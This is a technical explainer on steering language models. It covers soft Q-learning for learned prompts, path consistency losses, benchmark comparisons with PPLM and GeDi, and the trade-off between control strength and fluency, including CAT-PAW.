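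Bootstrapping is slow when the reward comes at the end. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, describe the simplest case, in which a table holds a separate value for every state and action. The first update corrects only the last token's value, and the second also corrects the value of the token before it. In a five-token prompt, the reward doesn't affect the first token's value until the fifth update. They expect neural networks to behave similarly. In the meantime, an error in one estimate can spread to others. The loss also includes only the sampled token's Q-value at each position, so the rest of the vocabulary gets no direct correction.

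### Reading logits as Q-values

Soft Q-learning changes what the generator is trying to maximise. It adds a bonus for randomness at every step:

J(π) = E[ R(z) + Σ_t H(π(·|s_t)) ]

E is the average over prompts that the generator writes, and H is the entropy, −Σ π(a) · log π(a). The entropy is zero if one token is certain and log n if n tokens are equally likely. The entropy bonus discourages the generator from settling on the first acceptable prompt it finds. Guo and colleagues omit α, which controls the size of the bonus. This is equivalent to setting α to 1.

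With this bonus, the optimal policy has a simple form. In any state, it maximises the sum of π(a) · [Q(a) − log π(a)] over all tokens, and the solution is

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ), where V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

V(s), the value of state s, is the expected future reward plus entropy when an optimal generator continues from s. The formula for V follows from the one for π because, under the optimal policy, log π(a) equals Q(a) − V. The expression in square brackets therefore equals V for every token, and so does its average.

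The formula for π is the same softmax that turns a language model's logits into probabilities, with Q-values in place of logits. A text generator therefore doesn't need a second network to estimate values. Guo and colleagues train the generator's logits as Q-values.

Ordinary language-model training fixes only the differences between the logits, which determine the next token's probabilities. When the logits are also Q-values, their overall level matters too, because it indicates how promising the prompt is so far. For example, adding 10 to each of the earlier logits of 2, 1 and −1 leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises V from 2.35 to 12.35.

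### The consistency condition

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, derived a condition that links the values and probabilities of the optimal policy. Adding a given token to a given prompt always produces the same longer prompt, so the Q-value of that token is its immediate reward plus the value of the next state: Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}). This leaves out a discount on later rewards, which the general formula includes. The optimal policy also satisfies log π(a_t|s_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t). Combining the two equations removes Q:

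V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}) = r_t − log π(a_t|s_t)

After the last token, V is zero, so under the condition the reward minus the log-probability is the same for every possible last token. If one token leads to a higher reward than another, its log-probability must be higher by exactly the difference in reward.

Nachum and colleagues also proved that, conversely, a policy and a set of values are optimal if they satisfy the condition for every state and action. A training algorithm can therefore measure how far the condition is from holding and reduce that error, an approach called path consistency learning.

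Adding a given token to a prompt always produces the same next state, which avoids a problem that *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) describes. When an action's outcome is random, older methods of this type need two independent samples of the next state to calculate an unbiased update, and usually only one is available. Here only the reward is random, since the frozen model may write a good or a bad passage after the same prompt. A squared loss handles this by moving the estimate towards the average reward.

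### An example with two prompts

Suppose the generator can write only two prompts for the topic of space, "comet orbit" with a reward of 3 and "tax law" with a reward of 1. For now, treat each complete prompt as a single action. The optimal value is

V = ln(e³ + e¹) ≈ 3.13

and the optimal probabilities are e^(3 − 3.13) ≈ 0.88 and e^(1 − 3.13) ≈ 0.12. With these probabilities, the average reward is 2.76 and the entropy is 0.37, which add up to 3.13. A generator that always wrote "comet orbit" would get a reward of 3 and no entropy, for a total of 3. One that chose at random would get 2 + 0.69 = 2.69.

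Suppose the generator starts with a probability of 0.5 for each prompt, and the target network already has the correct value of 3.13. The residual, −V + R − ln π, measures how far a prompt is from satisfying the condition.

| | "comet orbit" | "tax law" |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 3 | 1 |
| Optimal probability | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Residual at the start | +0.57 | −1.43 |

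The loss is half the square of the residual. Reducing it changes log π(z) in proportion to the residual, so training raises the probability of "comet orbit" and lowers that of "tax law". The updates stop when these probabilities reach 0.88 and 0.12, because both residuals are then zero.

Plain policy gradient would treat the same samples differently. Both rewards are positive, so a sample of "tax law" would increase its own probability. The probability of "comet orbit" would still approach 1 in the long run, because its updates are three times as large. In practice, policy-gradient methods usually subtract an average reward first, which stops a sample of "tax law" from increasing its own probability.

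It is optimistic to assume that the target network is correct. If both logits start at zero, V is only 0.69 and the residuals are +3 and +1. Each sample then raises the probability of its own prompt, as in policy gradient, until the estimate of V improves. If both prompts appear equally often, "Comet orbit" still gains at first because the push towards it is stronger.

The size of the rewards also matters, because they are weighed against the entropy bonus. If the two rewards were 30 and 10 instead of 3 and 1, the optimal probability of "tax law" would fall from 12% to about one in 500 million. But with rewards of 3 and 1, a single good prompt would have almost no chance of being chosen from the 3 × 10²³ possible strings of five tokens. Choosing uniformly among those strings would give an entropy bonus of about 54, far more than the reward of 3.

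Guo and colleagues' released code gives rewards a range from −50 to 50. This gap of 100 is large enough for one perfect five-token prompt to outweigh all the others combined if they all had the lowest reward. They tuned this scale, and in the restaurant task they also tried scales from 1 to 1,000. Soft Q-learning trained much more reliably across that range than policy gradient, which tended to collapse at unsuitable scales.

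### From one token to the whole prompt

Applied to one token at a time, the consistency condition gives the single-step loss

L₁ = ½ · ( −V̄(s_t) + V̄(s_{t+1}) + r_t − log π(a_t|s_t) )²

The values V̄ come from the target network, and the update changes only log π. In the original algorithm by Nachum and colleagues, the version that uses one network for both policy and values also updates the values directly.

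L₁ already solves one problem of ordinary Q-learning, because every token in the vocabulary takes part in the update. This is because log π(a_t|s_t) equals the logit of the chosen token minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 71% for "the", 26% for "we" and 3.5% for "NASA". If "NASA" is in the sample and has a positive residual, the update raises its logit in proportion to 0.965 and lowers those of "the" and "we" in proportion to 0.71 and 0.26, so the more probable a competing token is, the more its logit drops.

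L₁ still depends on bootstrapping. For example, when the two prompts are split into tokens, the generator first chooses "comet" or "tax", each with a probability of 0.5, and can then only finish with "orbit" or "law" respectively. If the untrained target network gives both unfinished prompts a value of 0, the single-step residual at the first token is the same for both. L₁ therefore doesn't favour "comet" until the target network has learned that it leads to a higher reward.

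The multi-step loss removes this delay. Writing out the consistency condition for every token from position t to the end and adding up the equations cancels all the values in between, since each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is the value at position t, the final reward R and the log-probabilities of the remaining tokens:

L₂ = ½ · ( −V̄(s_t) + R − Σ_{l ≥ t} log π(a_l|s_l) )²

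The sum runs from position t to the last token. At the first token, the residual is −V̄ + 3 + 0.69 for "comet orbit" and −V̄ + 1 + 0.69 for "tax law". The two differ by 2, the full difference in reward, from the first update. If V̄ is 3.13, the residuals are again +0.57 and −1.43.

A whole-prompt loss like this would be unsound in ordinary Q-learning. Nachum and colleagues point out that the hard maximum describes only what follows the best action, so rewards that come after a poor choice don't fit the equation. The soft condition holds along every sequence, including bad ones. "Tax law" has a low reward and a correspondingly low probability, so it satisfies the condition as exactly as "comet orbit" does. The generator can therefore learn from a bad prompt that another program wrote, without correcting for how often that program would have written it.

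The drawback of L₂ is that one reward covers the whole prompt, so a useless "and" in the middle of a good prompt can gain probability along with the words that work. Comparing many prompts can eventually show which tokens help. Guo and colleagues use both losses together.

In another task, the model reads a sentence and writes a second one that follows from it. With beam search, a version trained with only the single-step loss produced a single token as its entire answer. Its perplexity was 214, compared with 8.4 for the version trained with both losses. The classifier that supplied the reward still accepted 95% of these one-token answers, so a high topic or entailment score alone is weak evidence that an output is good.

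### Later uses of the same idea

Several later methods use consistency along whole sequences to train the language model's own weights. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates values from the model's own probabilities so that the consistency condition holds automatically at every token except the last, where the reward is applied. In competitive programming, the method solved more problems within ten attempts than PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and it could also learn from older solutions.

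Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, use a single squared residual for the entire answer and credit Guo and colleagues with a similar way of reading logits as Q-values. On six mathematics benchmarks, their method's average score was 1.3 percentage points higher than that of GRPO, another policy-gradient method. It also did better than PPO with 22.5% less training time. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* builds on this method and, like it, saves resources mainly by sampling only one answer per problem and using no separate value network.

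These results support the learning algorithm, but they are weak evidence that it works for prompts. The models were large, could already write, and were rewarded for correct answers. The prompt generator starts with random weights and gets its reward from two imperfect judges.

### What the generator trains on

No collection of good steering prompts existed, so Guo and colleagues relied on their noisy off-policy texts. They took the topics and keywords in these texts from PPLM's word lists, which gives the generator a better starting point than random strings. The method therefore draws on hand-written lists, as PPLM does.

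Path consistency learning trains the generator to give each noisy text a probability that depends on the text's reward. If a text has a low reward and the generator already gives it too high a probability, the residual is negative and training lowers that probability. Ordinary likelihood training would raise the probability of every text, however badly it steers the frozen model.

For the sentence-pair task, Guo and colleagues chose 50,000 training examples in which the second sentence had, on average, only a 50% probability of following from the first. The probability was below 20% for more than two-fifths of the examples. After likelihood training, 80% of the model's sentences followed from the input according to the classifier, compared with 96% after soft Q-learning. The second figure somewhat overstates the method's success, because the classifier also supplied part of the reward. Perplexity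 was also higher with soft Q-learning, at 8.4 compared with 5.5 for likelihood training.

Clavier and colleagues tested learning from lopsided data in a much simpler setting, a choice among three options with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. The best option made up less than a tenth of the data and the worst about four-fifths. Training with their consistency loss still reached the optimal probabilities, as did training with a variant closer to the method of Guo and colleagues. With only three options, however, even a rare one appears often. If an excellent prompt is missing from the noisy texts, it can come only from the generator's own attempts.

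Training therefore has two phases. In a warm-up phase, the generator learns only from the noisy texts and their rewards. After that, each round combines them with new prompts:

1. The software takes a batch of noisy texts, and the generator writes a batch of its own prompts.
2. The frozen model continues the prompts, and the classifier and language model score the continuations.
3. The generator calculates its logits for every token in both batches, and the target network calculates the values V̄.
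4. Gradient descent changes the generator's weights to reduce L₁ and L₂.
5. The target network moves a small step towards the generator: θ̄ ← ρ · θ̄ + (1 − ρ) · θ, where θ̄ stands for its weights and ρ is slightly below 1.

The released settings specify 501 epochs of 100 batches each, or about 50,000 batches in total. The experiments mostly ran on single consumer graphics processors of the time, with around 12 gigabytes of memory. This training takes place before anyone uses the prompts, and a topic the generator has not trained on would require more training, whereas PPLM needs only a new word list.

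### What the method depends on

Guo and colleagues say the results depend on the reward. They expect the entropy bonus to make the method less sensitive to a badly chosen reward, but they warn that such rewards can fail and call for careful checks before anyone deploys a trained model.

One of the paper's experiments shows how good the algorithm is at finding a classifier's weaknesses. It trained a generator to write one sentence that an entailment classifier would accept as following from any other sentence. The generator produced "the person saint-pierre-et-saint-paul is saint-pierre-et-saint-paul", which the classifier accepted for 97.4% of the test sentences. Fooling the classifier was the goal of that experiment, but it would be a failure in prompt generation, where the topic classifier is the same type of model. A weakness is somewhat harder to exploit with a prompt, because the classifier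 scores only what the frozen model writes, so the prompt would have to make the frozen model produce the text that fools the classifier.

Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is difficult to use for fine-tuning a model already trained on text by likelihood. According to Clavier and colleagues, this is because likelihood training doesn't settle the overall level of the logits, so a pretrained model may have a V of 2.35 at one token and 12.35 at the next, for no reason connected with reward. Suppose that all rewards are zero and the goal is only to stay close to the pretrained model. The model's probabilities are then already perfect, yet the loss includes a mismatch of 10, and training changes the weights to reduce it. Those changes are likely to disturb the probabilities as well.

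The prompt generator avoids this problem by starting from random weights, but that leaves it without any initial knowledge of English. Its objective doesn't push it toward English either, since the entropy bonus rewards randomness among all tokens. Other methods, such as those of Yuan and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues, instead use a KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from a pretrained model and so from ordinary language.

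Clavier and colleagues' solution is to measure logits and values relative to those of the pretrained model. With β as the strength of the KL penalty and the subscript "ref" for the pretrained model, the condition becomes

β · [ Q(s_t, a_t) − Q_ref(s_t, a_t) ] = r_t + β · [ V(s_{t+1}) − V_ref(s_{t+1}) ]

At the start of training, both brackets are zero, so a model with no reward to learn from stays exactly as it is.

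## What did the direct comparison with PPLM and GeDi find?

Prompts trained by reinforcement learning kept the frozen model on topic much more often than PPLM or GeDi did. The scoring model also predicted the resulting text far better than GeDi's text, though less well than PPLM's. Guo and colleagues obtained these results with one frozen model, seven topics and two automatic scores.

### How the test worked

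The seven topics and 20 openings come from PPLM's own test. The openings are stock essay phrases, such as "In summary", "It has been shown" and "The issue focused on", which Dathathri and colleagues picked at random from a library's list of sentence starters. None of them indicates a topic, so the topic has to come from the steering method.

Every method steered the same distilled GPT-2, and Guo and colleagues ran PPLM and GeDi with the developers' released code. GeDi's guide was four times as large as the model it steered, whereas in Krause and colleagues' main experiments it was a quarter of the size.

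The trained generator produced only one prompt per topic, and the frozen model wrote 100 continuations for each prompt, so each topic's result depends on a single prompt and each average depends on seven. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with maximum prompt lengths of 5, 10 and 15 tokens. They also trained prompt generators with policy gradient, after first using likelihood training on the noisy texts, and spent similar effort tuning both algorithms.

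The two models that supplied the training reward also scored the generated text. The zero-shot classifier measured topic accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100, and the distilled GPT-2 measured perplexity.

### The averages

| Method | Maximum prompt length | Topic accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | none | 20.68 | 13.07 |
| GeDi | none | 45.96 | 123.88 |
| Likelihood training only | 5 | 32.65 | 25.70 |
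| Soft Q-learning, noisy texts only | 5 | 44.45 | 25.77 |
| Likelihood training, then policy gradient | 5 | 64.33 | 25.52 |
| Soft Q-learning | 5 | 60.79 | 25.94 |
| Likelihood training, then policy gradient | 10 | 65.42 | 28.16 |
| Soft Q-learning | 10 | 70.58 | 26.95 |
| Likelihood training, then policy gradient | 15 | 71.68 | 28.71 |
| Soft Q-learning | 15 | 74.61 | 29.10 |

The fully trained prompts beat GeDi on both topic accuracy and perplexity. Soft Q-learning with five tokens has the lowest topic accuracy of the six, yet it is 15 points ahead of GeDi and has about a fifth of GeDi's perplexity. GeDi's perplexity is high on every topic, ranging from 80 to 204, while the highest figure for any learned prompt in the experiment is 35.

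PPLM's perplexity is about half that of the prompts and varies little between topics, from 12.4 to 13.6, but its topic accuracy is only about a third of theirs. Guo and colleagues conclude that the prompts offer a better trade-off. That is reasonable if gaining 40 to 54 points of topic accuracy is worth roughly doubling the perplexity, as it probably is for someone who wants text about space. The prompts also add almost nothing to generation time, unlike PPLM and GeDi.

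The comparison doesn't include the frozen model without steering, so it is unclear how much of PPLM's score of 20.68 is due to its steering. Some passages match a topic by chance, as 11.1% did in PPLM's own test, which used human judges and a larger model.

### Reward matters more than the choice of algorithm

The two partial versions, both limited to five tokens, help explain where the improvement comes from. In one, the generator learned only to imitate the noisy texts, without a reward. Its prompts scored 32.65, well below GeDi but 12 points above PPLM. The noisy texts contain topic names and keywords, so even an unrefined prompt puts some relevant words in front of the input.

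The other version used soft Q-learning on the same noisy texts and their rewards, but the generator never tested prompts of its own. It scored 44.45, slightly below GeDi. Letting the generator also learn from the rewards for its own prompts raised the score to 60.79, above GeDi's. Using the rewards for existing texts thus added about 12 points, and learning from the generator's own prompts added about 16 more.

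Perplexity stayed between 25.5 and 25.9 for all four five-token versions, although their topic accuracy ranged from 33 to 64. This is probably because the frozen model samples from its own unaltered probabilities given the prompt, so a better prompt changes the subject of the text without forcing unlikely words into it.

Policy gradient did about as well overall as soft Q-learning. At five tokens, policy gradient has both higher topic accuracy and lower perplexity, although Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that their soft Q-learning approach consistently outperforms earlier reinforcement-learning methods. Soft Q-learning is better on both measures at ten tokens. At fifteen, its topic accuracy is three points higher, but its perplexity is also marginally higher. Average topic accuracy across the three lengths is 68.7 for soft Q-learning and 67.1 for policy gradient.

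That 1.5-point gap is small compared with policy gradient's 21-point lead over GeDi. Most of the gain over decoding-time steering therefore comes from learning a prompt from reward, which either algorithm can do. Soft Q-learning's practical advantage is that it doesn't need a separate stage of likelihood training first, although it begins with a warm-up on the same noisy texts.

### Longer prompts and uneven topics

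Longer prompts scored higher on average with both algorithms. Guo and colleagues say this is because extra tokens give the generator more flexibility in steering the model. This pattern is much less regular for individual topics.

| Topic | Soft Q-learning, 10 tokens | Soft Q-learning, 15 tokens | Policy gradient, 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 29.6 | 48.1 | 40.2 |
| Politics | 86.6 | 77.9 | 81.5 |
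| Computers | 75.7 | 70.0 | 47.1 |
| Space | 58.4 | 87.4 | 82.6 |
| Religion | 71.3 | 75.5 | 76.2 |
| Science | 81.1 | 85.9 | 84.8 |
| Military | 91.4 | 77.4 | 89.3 |
| Average | 70.6 | 74.6 | 71.7 |

When the maximum prompt length rose from ten tokens to fifteen, soft Q-learning's score rose 29 points on space and 18 on legal, but fell 14 on military and 9 on politics. These changes more likely reflect which prompt each training run happened to settle on. Length alone can't explain the losses, because the generator could still have written the military prompt that scored 91 under the higher limit.

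One topic can also decide which algorithm has the higher average. At fifteen tokens, soft Q-learning leads policy gradient by three points on average, but only because it scores 23 points higher on computers. Over the other six topics, policy gradient averages 0.4 points higher.

Legal is the hardest topic for the prompts. With five tokens, the soft Q-learning prompt almost completely failed on it, scoring 11.79 compared with an average of 69 on the other six topics. This lowered its overall score by 8 points, more than twice the gap between soft Q-learning and policy gradient at this length.

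GeDi's accuracy also varied widely between topics. It did badly on two of the seven, possibly because the names of those topics split into two tokens and the released guide had learned only single-token names. Its average on the other five was at most 64, which it would have reached only by scoring zero on both of the weak topics. GeDi may therefore have been about as accurate on those five as the five-token prompts, though its perplexity would still have been far worse.

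Later evidence suggests that GeDi is more reliable on topics it was trained on. Lorandi and Belz tested topic control with categories such as business, world news, and science and technology, which match those in GeDi's training data. GeDi and a system called Prior CTG scored far higher than the other systems on average control. They were also the only two that did well on every topic in every dataset, while the others struggled with business and world news.

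### The prompts that the generators found

Guo and colleagues published one set of prompts for each algorithm, apparently from the five-token experiments.

| Topic | Soft Q-learning | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | legal space religion and space | there liable injunction |
| Politics | the primary referendum is | the primary referendum was |
| Computers | macintoshintoshintoshintosh | the macintoshintosh |
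| Space | legal space science and space | comet asteroid spaceship |
| Religion | space legal religion religion religion | faith faith faith salvation |
| Science | the chemical microscope is | climate research chemistry |
| Military | arms defense battalion battalion cavalry | the cavalry battalion a |

Almost all the content words in the prompts appear in PPLM's word lists, which Guo and colleagues used to build the noisy training texts. "Comet", "asteroid" and "spaceship" are on the space list, "liable" and "injunction" are on the legal list, and "Macintosh" is on the computers list. The generators selected and combined these words. For several topics, the two algorithms made nearly the same choice. Their politics prompts differ only in the last word, both computer prompts repeat a fragment of "Macintosh", and both military prompts contain "battalion" and "cavalry".

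Selection matters because the lists contain many words that are only weakly related to the topic. The legal list includes "will", "order" and "party", and the military list includes "leave", "major" and "front". PPLM's score counts every word on a list, so a sentence with "will" in it can score as legal. A prompt that relies on "will" gets little reward from the topic classifier because the word doesn't make the frozen model write about law, while a prompt that relies on "injunction" gets a large reward.

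The repeated fragment "intosh" works as a prompt, although it looks like a malfunction. After this prompt and the opening "This essay discusses", the frozen model wrote about hardware and software for Mac OS X and Linux. The fragment rarely occurs in English outside "Macintosh" and a few names, which probably makes it a strong cue for computers. The reward does not discourage repetition or unfinished phrases in the prompt itself.

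The prompt that soft Q-learning learned for the legal topic explains its score of 11.79. That prompt, "legal space religion and space", mentions space twice and differs by one word from its prompt for the space topic, "legal space science and space". Given the legal prompt and the opening "This essay discusses", the frozen model wrote about "the idea of space and time as a space". With policy gradient's legal prompt, "there liable injunction", the model wrote a passage in which a court grants an injunction to the defendants.

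Anyone who read the failed continuation would see what was wrong with the prompt, but the generator never reads it and learns only from a numerical score. A more recent method, *RLPE* (2026), gives the prompt writer this missing information. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to read records of another model's attempts at a task and then write a single prompt to improve that model's performance. As in the 2021 method, the finished prompt can be reused without running the prompt writer again.

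### What the frozen model wrote about space

The published continuations of "In summary" show the kind of text being scored. The soft Q-learning prompt led to the passage about theories of space and NASA, which reads like the abstract of a research paper. With "comet asteroid spaceship", the frozen model wrote that an "asteroid asteroid ship" was about to make its maiden flight, then quoted NASA on the discovery of "a new home for the world's first black hole". Both passages are clearly about space and mostly grammatical, but they are nonsense, which neither the classifier nor the perplexity score was designed to detect.

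GeDi's continuation opens with "Space Station - Farm Station", credits an article to "Maregnus Spirit Experimentator", and invents other names and technical terms. The first two words establish the topic, but a language model could hardly have predicted the rest, and GeDi's average perplexity for space is 117. Some of its other samples are readable. For space and the opening "This essay discusses", it wrote one short sentence about a NASA satellite mission. For religion, however, it went off topic and praised a version of Android.

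PPLM's continuation mentions "some important news from the moment of the year" and then two major planets, one with a mass of 5.8 billion tons. This is on topic, but PPLM's military sample begins with almost the same sentence and turns into an announcement about a software update. The samples for "This essay discusses" are even more alike. For five of the seven topics, the next words are "how you can build". The space sample continues with a healthy diet, the religion sample with a video game, and the legal and military samples with a community. The runs may have started from the same random seed, with steering too weak to change most of the tokens.

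These samples also suggest why PPLM's perplexity is so low. Guo and colleagues report using a decoding rule that stops the model from writing the same pair of tokens twice, but PPLM's samples break it repeatedly. In the military essay, the clause "they are the ones who need help", about some unnamed people, appears in two consecutive sentences. Repeated sentences are very easy for a scoring model to predict, so the repetition lowers the passage's perplexity even though the passage has nothing to do with the military.

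## Why does stronger control tend to make text worse?

Stronger control gives the attribute model more influence relative to the frozen model, and text can get a high attribute score without being good English. In the 2021 comparison, PPLM mostly missed the topic, and GeDi produced text to which the scoring model assigned very low probability. Both methods have settings for the strength of control, so other settings would have given different results.

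### Raising the classifier to a power

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, describe PPLM, GeDi and two similar methods with one formula:

p_ω(x) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)^ω

The exponent ω is the strength of control. At 0 the frozen model is unchanged, and at 1 the formula is Bayes' rule.

Suppose 10% of the frozen model's continuations of "In summary" are about space, and a classifier scores each of these 0.9 and each of the others 0.1. With ω = 1, the two groups have equal weights, 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1, so half of the steered text is about space. With ω = 2, the weights are 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 and 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009, so 90% of the steered text is about space.

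| ω | Share about space | KL divergence from the frozen model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.76 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 2.21 |

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. The first 40 percentage points of control require 0.51 nats and the next 40 require another 1.25, so the same gain requires more divergence as control gets stronger.

In this example, the passages about space don't get worse. They all have the same score, so their relative proportions don't change, and the divergence can't exceed 2.30 nats (the natural logarithm of 10) even if every passage is about space. A filter that discards off-topic text would have the same effect.

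Stronger control tends to make text worse because on-topic texts differ in score, and a larger ω amplifies those differences. For example, a sensible paragraph about a space mission might score 0.6 and a string of space words 0.99, while the frozen model gives the paragraph 100 times the probability of the string. With ω = 1, the paragraph is still 61 times as likely as the string, and with ω = 3 it is 22 times as likely. With ω = 10, the string is 1.5 times as likely as the paragraph.

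Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, found a similar pattern for single tokens. They studied activation steering, which adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a strength α, to the hidden states. In their simplified model, this multiplies each token's probability by a ratio raised to the power α. The ratio measures how much more common the token is in on-topic contexts than in others. Here is an example with ratios of 1 for "the", 4 for "moon" and 6 for "orbit":

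| α | "the" | "moon" | "orbit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 33% | 53% | 13% |
| 4 | 2% | 62% | 35% |
| 8 | below 0.1% | 26% | 74% |
| 16 | below 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

"Moon" fits the topic, but as control gets stronger its probability rises and then falls, because "orbit" has a slightly higher ratio and eventually takes all the probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that most tokens in their model behave like "moon", and they confirmed the theory's predictions on eleven real language models. They suggest that there is a useful middle range of strength that favours topic words without collapsing the distribution onto a few of them.

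### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same target

Chatbot developers commonly fine-tune a language model by maximising a reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model:

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible π is

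π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is log p(a|x), then exp(r/β) equals p(a|x)^(1/β). This is the steering formula with ω = 1/β, so halving the penalty doubles the exponent.

The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives, is short. Solving the formula for π* for the reward and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

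The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. In the space example with β = 0.5, J is −1.46 when half the text is about space, −1.20 at 90% and −1.24 at 98.8%. The highest of the three is at 90%, the share that ω = 2 gave before.

With no penalty, the best policy writes only the text with the highest reward, or the few texts that tie for it. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective doesn't reward variety. The explicit penalty may matter less in practice, since according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), it often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted by a set amount.

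### Same target, different approximations

Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to bring its output distribution closer to the target, while PPLM and similar methods try to sample from the target during generation. Text can therefore be bad because the target gives high probability to the wrong texts or because the method approximates the target poorly.

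With perfect estimates, reweighting one token at a time reaches the target exactly when ω = 1, but not when ω is higher. Suppose one candidate token always leads to texts that score 0.5, and another leads equally often to texts that score 0.9 and 0.1. Both have an expected score of 0.5, so with ω = 2 a token-by-token method multiplies each token's probability by 0.5², or 0.25. To match the target, it should multiply the second token's probability by the average of 0.9² and 0.1², which is 0.41.

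Estimates for unfinished text are also unreliable. When Krause and colleagues used GeDi to avoid toxic text, one guide sometimes caused GPT-2 to stop in the middle of a sentence. They thought this probably happened because the guide couldn't confidently classify a text as harmless until it had ended, and so favoured ending early. They fixed this by adding a prior in favour of "non-toxic" and making the filter stricter.

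A learned prompt avoids token-by-token reweighting, but it can only produce distributions that the frozen model gives in response to some prompt, and these may not include the optimum π*. For example, if no short prompt makes the model write reliably about law, training the prompt for longer can't help.

### A likelihood reward is only part of a KL penalty

Guo and colleagues didn't penalise the KL divergence between the steered text and the frozen model's usual text. They rewarded the log-likelihood of the text, which looks similar but leaves something out. The KL penalty has two parts:

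−KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π₀(x)] + H(π)

The first part is the average log-likelihood under the original model. The second is the entropy of the generated text, which rewards variety. The reward for the prompts has no entropy term.

Suppose the frozen model gives three possible continuations probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the steered model keeps these proportions, the KL penalty is zero and the average log-likelihood under the frozen model is −1.03. If it always writes the first continuation, the KL penalty rises to 0.69, but the average log-likelihood improves to −0.69. A likelihood reward therefore favours predictable text, while a KL penalty preserves the frozen model's variety.

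Soft Q-learning's entropy bonus doesn't offset this, because it applies to the prompt's tokens and not the continuation's. Still, the pull towards predictable text seems to have been weak in the experiment, since prompts trained without any reward led to about the same perplexity as equally long prompts trained with it.

### The settings that move each method along the curve

Dathathri and colleagues generated passages from the opening "The potato" on the topic of science, changing only PPLM's step size. At step sizes up to 0.005, the passages were about crops and nutrition. From 0.01 to 0.04, they mentioned researchers, genes and electrons, and remained readable. At 0.05 the text broke down into repetitions of "experiment", a word on the science list, and at 0.1 the repetition began after seven words.

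The step size at which text breaks down varies between samples. Some passages with the same opening and topic collapsed at 0.03, and stopping the updates after 20 tokens made them much less repetitive. Lowering the fusion weight κ can also restore fluency. The best step size depends on the model and task. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues used 0.03 on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, while Krause and colleagues found that 0.25 worked best on GPT2-XL.

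GeDi's exponent and filter set how strongly it steers the text. Krause and colleagues note that filtering concentrates probability on fewer tokens, which tends to improve quality but reduce variety. Stronger control may therefore make outputs more alike before it produces bad English.

Stronger control can reduce quality only slightly when the guiding model has been trained on the topic. In Krause and colleagues' test on news topics, GeDi raised the relevance of sports texts from 1.31 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, while linguistic quality fell only from 3.49 to 3.44 on a four-point scale. A similar gain in relevance for business texts came with a larger drop in quality, from 3.44 to 3.21.

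Learned prompts have no setting that adjusts the strength of control during generation, so a user who wants stronger control has to train a new one. In the 2021 comparison, longer prompts raised both average topic accuracy and perplexity. Different weights for the topic and likelihood scores could shift the balance further, but Guo and colleagues weighted the two equally, so the experiment covers only a small range of the possible trade-offs.

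### CAT-PAW: measuring the curve and steering at better moments

Gu and colleagues measured how fast fluency falls as control gets stronger. They tested PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. FUDGE reweights candidate tokens with a classifier that looks one token ahead, and DExperts contrasts a language model trained on wanted text with one trained on unwanted text. They used each method to continue "My dog died" and "The food is awful" in a positive tone, increasing the control strength from zero until the text degenerated.

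They then fitted a straight line to the smooth part of each curve. Its slope is the rise in perplexity as a separate classifier's probability that the text is positive increases. The table gives this rise per 10 percentage points.

| Method | Original | With CAT-PAW's word-list regulator |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 13.7 | 5.7 |
| GeDi | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| FUDGE | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| DExperts | 6.5 | 3.0 |

The methods sampled from different numbers of top tokens, between 10 and 200, so comparisons between rows are rough. The two columns are easier to compare because each row uses the same sampling for both.

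Gu and colleagues observed that steering often inserts topic words where they don't fit, and they propose CAT-PAW as a remedy. In one example, PPLM steered a passage about the potato towards the military. After "it was also one of the world's first", the frozen model's most likely next words included "vegetables", "crops" and "foods". PPLM produced "war", and the passage ended in "it was war war for war". With CAT-PAW, the sentence continued with "major crops". A military word came later, after "the main food source of the British", where the frozen model already gave "army" and "navy" a high probability.

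The regulator adjusts the exponent at every position:

strength at this position = λ · t / τ

Here λ is the chosen strength, t is the total probability that the frozen model gives to the words on the topic list, and τ is a threshold, unrelated to the one in GeDi's filter. The regulator steers harder when the list words are already more likely. For PPLM and the topic of space, τ was 0.005, so the strength drops to a fifth of λ if the list words have a total probability of 0.1% and rises to four times λ if they have 2%.

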